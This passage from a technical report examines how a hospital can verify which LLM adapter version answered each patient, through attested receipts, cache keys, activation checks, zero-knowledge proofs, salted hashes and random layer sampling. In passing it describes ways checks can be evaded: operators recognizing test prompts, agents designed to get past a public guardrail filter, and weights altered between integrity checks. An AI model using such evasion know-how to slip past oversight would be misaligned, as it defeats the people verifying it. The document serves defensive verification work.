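**The server reuses results from an older adapter.** Suppose every question to the hospital's assistant starts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. The server processes them with version 7 of the adapter at 9:00 and saves the results in its cache. Version 8 replaces version 7 at 9:05, and a patient then asks a 100-token question. If the server reuses the saved results, version 7 will have processed about 95% of the prompt, but the receipt will list only version 8.

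This can happen if the cache's lookup key leaves out the adapter, as in the three programs that Song and colleagues examined, or identifies it only by name. Putting the manifest's hash in the key prevents both. Servers typically divide a prompt into blocks and compute a key for each. The key for block j could be

kⱼ = H(kⱼ₋₁ || tokensⱼ || manifest hash)

Version 8 has a different manifest, so it can't match any block saved under version 7. The receipt then needs no separate field for cached results, because everything the server reuses comes from the adapter listed on the receipt. Adding a secret value for each customer would also stop one customer from checking what another had asked.

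### What a valid receipt proves

If every check passes, the hospital knows that software with a particular measurement held the signing key and reported that it used version 7 for this answer. Whether the report is true depends on the software, and Tsyrulnikov states that AIR assumes the program hashes the data it actually processed. An AIR receipt covers only the main processor, so the client needs separate evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

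In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of several services, found software that passed attestation but didn't deserve trust. Every Phala model it examined on RedPill started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. The login keys were in a measured start-up script, so the measurement was correct and no check by the client could fix the problem. Anyone who logged in might have been able to read prompts or interfere with the program that signed receipts.

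Phala cautions that a passing check identifies a reviewed release only if the client has its own list of acceptable measurements. It also labels each claim about a provider as proven by hardware, worked out by a verifier, or merely asserted by an operator. The hospital's receipt would benefit from similar labels, since an auditor might otherwise give the VM's clock the same weight as the hash of the answer.

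An accurate receipt can still accompany a harmful answer. The filter tested in *Proof-of-Guardrail* caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A developer could also study the public filter and design an agent to get past it.

A receipt is evidence only about the response it accompanies, so an operator could answer selected patients through an unapproved program and issue no receipt. The hospital's client should therefore refuse answers that lack one. Guan's design lets the client mark a receipt as required, and a service that can't produce one must then return an error.

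### Evidence that doesn't need trusted hardware

All of this relies on the chip makers. Other methods try to identify which model answered by examining the answers or repeating some of the computation.

Statistical tests send a service many prompts and compare its answers with those of a known copy of the model. Fingerprinting looks for patterns characteristic of one model. Guan describes an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and appeared in 187 research papers. Their performance differed from the official versions by as much as 47%, and about 46% of the endpoints tested failed a fingerprint check. These methods catch crude substitutions, but some services passed the check and still behaved differently from the official versions.

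They are less suited to the hospital's question. Versions 7 and 8 share a base model and may give the same answer to most prompts. A test of the whole service also can't establish what happened in one conversation. If the server used the wrong adapter for 1% of requests, 100 test prompts would have a 37% chance of missing every case, even if the tester could always recognize an answer from the wrong adapter. An operator who could recognize the test prompts would pass every time.

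Another approach examines activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it answers. Guan mentions SVIP, a scheme that requires the provider to reveal evidence from inside the model. In a simple version, the server would save a small sample of activations with each answer. A checker with the same weights would run the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compare the resulting activations with the saved sample. This takes less time than generating the answer again because the model can process all the known tokens together.

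The hospital is well placed to do this because it has its own adapter and anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. But it would have to allow for rounding, since Li and colleagues found that the same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware. Tsyrulnikov also points out that production systems don't reproduce results bit for bit. This noise might be hard to distinguish from the difference between two similar adapters.

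Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the noise by proving that the service carried out a fixed computation with committed weights. The hardware wouldn't need to be trustworthy, and the weights could stay secret. The obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 8 billion multiplications per token, or 2.4 trillion for a 300-token answer. Comparing a question with each of a million 128-number vectors takes 128 million multiplications, about 19,000 times fewer than generating the answer, and the search that Avramov and colleagues proved in 0.8 seconds skips most of those comparisons. Proof methods have shortcuts for large matrices, so proving time won't scale exactly with the number of multiplications, but a proof for each answer still looks impractical for a chat service. *Proof-of-Guardrail* also calls such proofs prohibitive.

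| Method | Evidence about one response? | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attested receipt | Yes | Trust in the hardware and the measured software |
| Statistical test or fingerprint | No, only about the service | Many answers, and usually a reference copy of the model |
| Activation check | Yes, within a tolerance | The same weights and the prompt |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | A commitment to the weights, and a provider willing to do the proving |

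Receipts and repeated computation work well together. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 answers a month, chooses 100 at random and reruns them on its own computer. If the service had used the wrong adapter for 5% of the answers, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. Because the operator has already signed a receipt stating which version produced each answer, it can't change its account after a check fails.

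### Privacy and how long to keep receipts

Phala's receipts contain hashes rather than the text of prompts. A hash hides a long, unusual message well, but someone can recover a short or predictable one by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. If the interaction checker accepts pairs from a list of 2,000 drugs, anyone with the receipt could hash all of the roughly two million possible pairs in seconds and find out which drugs a patient asked about. A response of "yes" or "no" would be even easier to guess.

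As with event-log entries, adding a secret random number, which Tsyrulnikov calls a salt, before hashing prevents such guesses. The hospital and the patient would each keep the salt with their copy of the conversation. The disadvantage is that an auditor then needs the salt as well as the text.

The adapter's hash can be just as revealing. If the hospital uses a particular adapter only for oncology, a receipt with that hash suggests that the receipt's owner has cancer. Anyone who saw two such receipts could tell that they came from the same department's assistant. The loader should therefore salt the artifact hashes too. Serial numbers reveal how many answers the service gave between any two receipts. A separate counter for each customer would hide the service's total but still show patients how many answers the hospital received.

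Access rules help only while the operator holds the receipts. Phala, for example, releases a receipt only to someone with the credential that made the request. Once a patient forwards a receipt to a lawyer or an insurer, those rules don't limit who can read it, so the salts are still necessary.

A complaint about a dose may arrive years after the conversation, when a receipt kept for only a day would be gone. The hospital should save each receipt as it arrives, along with the quote and the public key and certificates needed to verify both. It can't rely on finding the key later, because Sharif's draft recommends removing an old key from the public list 30 days after its replacement and keeping a copy only in the provider's archive.

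Long retention conflicts with a patient's request to delete a conversation. Salts partly solve this. The hospital can delete the text and the salt but keep the receipt, which still shows that the service gave an answer at a certain time. If the salt was long and random, nobody can then connect the receipt to the text by guessing the words, provided the operator and any auditor have also deleted their copies of the salt.

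## What measuring on every request would cost

The adapter hash on a patient's receipt may be weeks old, because the loader computed it when it admitted version 7. A cautious hospital might want the service to hash the adapter again for every answer. The time that any such check takes is roughly

time = bytes hashed / hashing speed + time to get a quote + time to sign + time to verify

The client does the verifying, and the service does the rest.

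At boot, the service proves its platform and checks the 16 GB of base weights. When a new adapter arrives, the loader hashes 84 MB and signs a statement. For each answer, the service hashes a few kilobytes of text and signs a receipt. Measuring everything on every request would repeat the boot and loading work for each answer.

### One attested answer and a session of fifty

PAL\*M, which attests training and test runs, can also attest answers. When Chantasantitam and colleagues timed this with Llama 3.1 8B, one attested answer took 43.31 seconds, compared with 14.54 seconds without the measurements. Hashing took 27.17 seconds, nearly all of it on the 15 GB of weights, and producing the hardware evidence took 0.75 seconds.

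A session of 50 prompts took 256.19 seconds with the measurements and 227.02 without. Hashing took about a second longer than it had for the single answer, because the program hashed the model once for the whole session. The measurements added about 29 seconds in both cases, which comes to about 0.6 seconds per prompt in the 50-prompt session.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report these overheads as 66% and 11%, but those figures are shares of the total time. Measuring increased the time by 198% and 13% compared with runs without it. A share of the total can never reach 100%, so it understates how much time a slow check adds.

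The 14.54 seconds probably includes loading the model, since the session's prompts averaged only 4.5 seconds each. If the service already had the model in memory, an extra 29 seconds per answer would be even more noticeable.

### Timings from other systems

Three other systems described earlier also have published timings.

| System | What the time covers | Time | When the service pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
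| PAL\*M | Hashing a 15 GB model | 27–28 s | Each attested answer or session |
| PAL\*M | Processor and GPU evidence | 0.75–0.92 s | Each attested answer or session |
| Omega | Attesting the platform | 8.3 s | Once per user |
| Omega | Attesting the model | 15.6 s | First use |
| Omega | Attesting the agent | 1.6 s | First use |
| Omega | Attesting the input and output | About 0.2 s | Each request |
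| Modelwrap | Checking disk blocks during a load | Load takes about 80% longer | Each load from disk |
| Private adapter on Intel TDX | Encryption, protocol and network | 0.23–0.27 s | Each request |
| Private adapter on Intel TDX | Restart until ready, 8-billion-parameter model | 158–182 s | Each restart |

These figures aren't directly comparable. PAL\*M uses the SHA-256 hash on an Intel machine, while Omega uses SHA-384 on an AMD one. Bodea and colleagues also tested Omega without its trusted boot and excluded measurement time from their end-to-end comparison with other systems. The rows still show why Omega keeps old measurements, since repeating all four steps would take 25.7 seconds per request, compared with 0.2 seconds for the input and output alone.

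Modelwrap's figure is for the worst case, in which every block comes from a fast disk. According to Tinfoil, the hash tree takes up another 0.8% of disk space. Preparing an image is a one-time job that took about four minutes for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes for a 554 GB one.

The quarter of a second that Li and colleagues measured is the difference between how long a remote client waited and how long the same model took when it ran directly in the VM. It includes no time for hashing weights. With the 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor, requests took about 11 seconds, so the extra time was only 2% of the wait. On their confidential GPU, a typical booking answer took 0.41 seconds to generate, and an extra quarter of a second would increase that by more than 60%.

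The restart time includes much more than attestation. After the adapter's owner sent the key, the service took an average of 29 seconds to prepare the 8-billion-parameter model and 9.4 seconds to prepare the smallest model. In a separate test, Secure Boot, which lets only signed boot software run, added about three seconds to each restart.

### The hospital's 84 MB adapter

PAL\*M hashed 15 GB of weights in about 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB a second. At that speed, the loader could hash the hospital's adapter in 0.15 seconds. Hashing the base model as well would take 29 seconds, and hashing the hospital's 60 GB index would add nearly two minutes.

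The table applies these speeds to a service that answers 7.61 requests a second (about 657,000 a day), the rate used earlier. The times are for one worker, meaning one program hashing or signing.

| Approach | Time per answer | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the base model and the adapter for every answer | 29 s | 222 days |
| Hash the adapter for every answer | 0.15 s | 28 hours |
| Hash each adapter once, when it loads | None | 5 seconds |
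| Sign every receipt with a key held in the VM | 0.5 ms | 5 minutes |
| Get one quote a minute, with GPU evidence, for a batch of receipts | 2 ms | 20 minutes |

Rehashing the base model for every answer would keep 222 workers busy all day. Rehashing only the adapter is feasible but would still occupy slightly more than one worker. The patient might not notice a delay, because the main processor could hash the adapter while the GPU generated the answer. If the service hashes an adapter only when it loads, hashing the 33 or so new versions a day takes five seconds in total.

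Signing and batching connect an answer to a hash that the loader already has. Hashing at each load, together with the signed receipts and one-minute batches described earlier, would take less than half an hour of one worker's time per day, much of it spent waiting for the GPU's evidence.

After a restart, the loader has to hash all 1,000 adapters again. That is 84 GB, which takes one worker about two and a half minutes. The loader could spread this out by hashing each adapter when the first request for it arrives.

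### Faster hashing

PAL\*M's Python software hashed a dataset at about 1.8 GB a second, more than three times as fast as it hashed the weights, so the hardware didn't limit its speed on the weights. At the faster speed, hashing the hospital's adapter would take less than 0.05 seconds.

But the slower speed does seem typical of simple software. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about several parties' private data, using the same models of processor and GPU. At start-up, the system took 59 to 68 seconds to hash the weights of two models, one that answers the questions and one that checks the answers for leaks. If both use two bytes per weight, they total 31 to 35 GB, so the speed was again about half a gigabyte a second.

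A processor can also hash two blocks at once. Biggers (2025), who added this to the Linux kernel's disk check, found that it nearly doubled hashing speed on some processors. Disk reads became roughly 35% faster, although Biggers warns that this figure varies a lot between runs. Tinfoil plans to use the improvement, which arrived in Linux 6.19. If Modelwrap gained the full 35%, checking would lengthen a load by about a third instead of 80%.

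A Merkle tree also saves time by letting several workers hash different blocks of a file at once, whereas a single SHA-256 hash has to process the file from beginning to end. Eight workers, each running at PAL\*M's speed, could check the 16 GB base model in under four seconds if memory supplied the data fast enough. That would usefully shorten boot, but it is still too slow to repeat for every answer.

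### How many quotes a machine can produce

Duddu and He measured how long quotes and signatures take when several parties share a computation. Hardware quotes took 9.2 to 10.9 milliseconds per party with two parties, and 6.1 to 6.6 milliseconds with six, because one quote can cover a whole batch. Signing instead with a key that the hardware had attested once took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds per party.

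Their results imply that an Intel TDX quote takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds, which would allow at least 200 quotes a second. The example service gives 7.61 answers a second, so it could get a new processor quote for each one.

But in the PAL\*M tests, the processor and GPU together took at least 0.7 seconds to produce their evidence. At 0.75 seconds per set, one machine could produce only 1.3 sets a second. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured 1.16 seconds for the whole exchange on TDX with an H200 GPU, including the verifier's decision. That figure is optimistic in some respects, because they ran the verifier on the same host and skipped the explicit check of the TDX quote, as their hardware was a pre-production version. A signed statement about an application inside the VM added only 0.015 seconds.

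The service could refresh the processor's quote for each answer but the GPU's evidence only once a minute. But the operator's host runs part of the quoting process, so a slow or hostile host could hold up every answer that needed a new quote. A signing key held inside the VM avoids this dependence on the host.

Restarts create a burst of demand because all 1,000 customers then want evidence containing their own random challenge. Producing 1,000 sets of evidence at 0.75 seconds each would take more than 12 minutes. The loader could instead combine the challenges in a Merkle tree and put the root in one quote. The verifiers should be able to handle the burst, since *CCxTrust* (2024) describes a server that handled attestations from more than 10,000 machines at no more than 1.2 seconds per request.

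Clients have little to do once they have checked the platform. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports that checking the evidence from an attested gateway took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and setting up the encrypted session took about 4 milliseconds. Both steps happen once per session, and the model behind the gateway typically took 1.3 seconds to begin its reply. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) measured a similar relay, which took 12 milliseconds to open a session and then a median of 5.7 milliseconds to handle a small request. A 4 MB request took 183 milliseconds because the relay must encrypt and forward every byte. A patient who uploads a scan would therefore wait longer than one who types a question, even if the service did no extra hashing.

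### When measuring again adds assurance

Hashing an adapter again is useful only if something could have changed it since the last check. The host can't alter a copy in protected memory, so the main danger there is software inside the VM.

Suppose a faulty tool exploits a bug in the model server and overwrites part of the hospital's adapter. If the loader runs at a higher privilege level than the server, it can detect the change by hashing the adapter again. It could also detect accidental damage this way. But an attacker who has taken over the loader or the kernel can make the loader report the old hash, however often it measures the adapter.

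The loader would also have to check the copy of the weights in GPU memory, because the GPU computes answers from that copy, but the copy in main memory is the easiest to hash. Checking the GPU's copy means transferring it back and trusting the driver to return the real contents. Even then, the hash would cover only the moment of the check, so an attacker who knew that a check came before every answer could change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next.

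Checking at unpredictable times therefore seems more worthwhile than checking on every request. The base model and all 1,000 adapters come to 100 GB, which one worker could hash in about three minutes. Hashing them at a random moment in each hour would take about 5% of the worker's time and reveal any lasting change in main memory within two hours. The service's receipts would then show which answers it had given since the last check that passed.

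Hashing before each answer is easier to justify when requests are rare and a single wrong answer could do serious harm. A hospital might use a separate adapter to calculate chemotherapy doses 50 times a day. Hashing it each time would take less than eight seconds a day. This would detect whether a bug had corrupted the adapter before it could affect a dose, although an attacker in control of the loader could still get past the check.

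### Adapters that leave memory and come back

If the server removes an adapter from the GPU but keeps it in the VM's protected main memory, the loader doesn't need to hash it again before the adapter goes back onto the GPU, because the host can't alter it in the meantime.

An adapter needs another check each time the server reads it from disk again. Suppose the VM had room for only 100 of the 1,000 adapters and requests were spread evenly among the customers. Nine out of ten requests would then need an adapter from disk, and hashing these adapters would take slightly more than one worker's full time. Each patient whose request needed a reload would also wait at least 0.15 seconds longer. In practice, some customers are busier than others, so fewer requests would need a reload. Keeping all the adapters in protected main memory avoids both the reloads and the repeated checks.

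Modelwrap's disk check protects a reload just as it protects the first load, and the loader doesn't have to do anything. Li and colleagues encrypt their adapter and tie its identifier, manifest version and hash to the encryption, so a package that someone has altered or relabeled fails to decrypt. This check also takes time, because the VM has to process all 84 MB.

### Physical attacks

Someone with physical access to the server could attach a device to the wires between the processor and its memory, or swap the GPU. Omega's and PAL\*M's guarantees do not cover physical attacks.

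Measuring more often is a poor defense against physical attacks and stolen hardware keys. An attacker who can physically tamper with an adapter in memory may also be able to change the loader or the hash that the loader checks the adapter against. An attacker with a stolen hardware key could forge a fresh attestation quote for every false answer.

Limiting who can touch the machine makes more sense. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assurance about the data center where a confidential VM runs. If the hospital's verifier could confirm that the VM was in a well-guarded building, an attacker would have to get past the guards as well as the hardware. The hospital would then be trusting whoever runs the building, which is a problem if that is the operator the hardware was supposed to keep out.

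### Checking a few layers at random

A service can reduce the overhead further by checking only part of a model each time. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for models on phones and other small devices, and is designed to let a manufacturer stop resellers from replacing the model it installed.

The manufacturer first adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer produces a hidden signature when given secret inputs. While the model is answering, a protected part of the device chooses a few layers at random every 100 tokens. It copies them into protected memory, runs the secret inputs through them and checks their signatures. If a signature is wrong, the device stops the model.

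This slowed the models by an average of 8% to 9%. The alternative on such devices, running the whole model in protected memory, slowed them by between 473% and 626%.

If a model has L layers, an attacker has changed t of them, and each check samples k, the chance of escaping r checks is

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]ʳ

C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from L. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 36-layer model in which four layers have been changed and each check samples four. The attacker escapes a single check 61% of the time, but all ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation only 0.7% of the time.

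Detection is less likely for short answers and small changes. If the attacker changes only one layer, the chance of escaping all ten checks is 31%. In a 300-token answer, which gets only three checks, that chance rises to 70%.

The method also doesn't suit a service with customer adapters. An adapter can change an answer while leaving every base layer intact, so sampling those layers wouldn't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues therefore monitor the model's memory and block any modification while it runs, which relies on a trusted operating system. But the example service legitimately changes adapters about 33 times a day. Full fine-tuned models would fail as well. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all the layers of a Llama model, every layer lost its signature.

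Random sampling could still work with ordinary hashes. The manifest could list a separate hash for each of the adapter's 32 layers, and the loader could check one random layer per request. A layer is about 2.6 MB, so each check would take about 5 milliseconds. If an attacker had changed one layer, the loader would have a 96% chance of finding the change within 100 requests, but dozens of patients might have received answers from the altered adapter by then.
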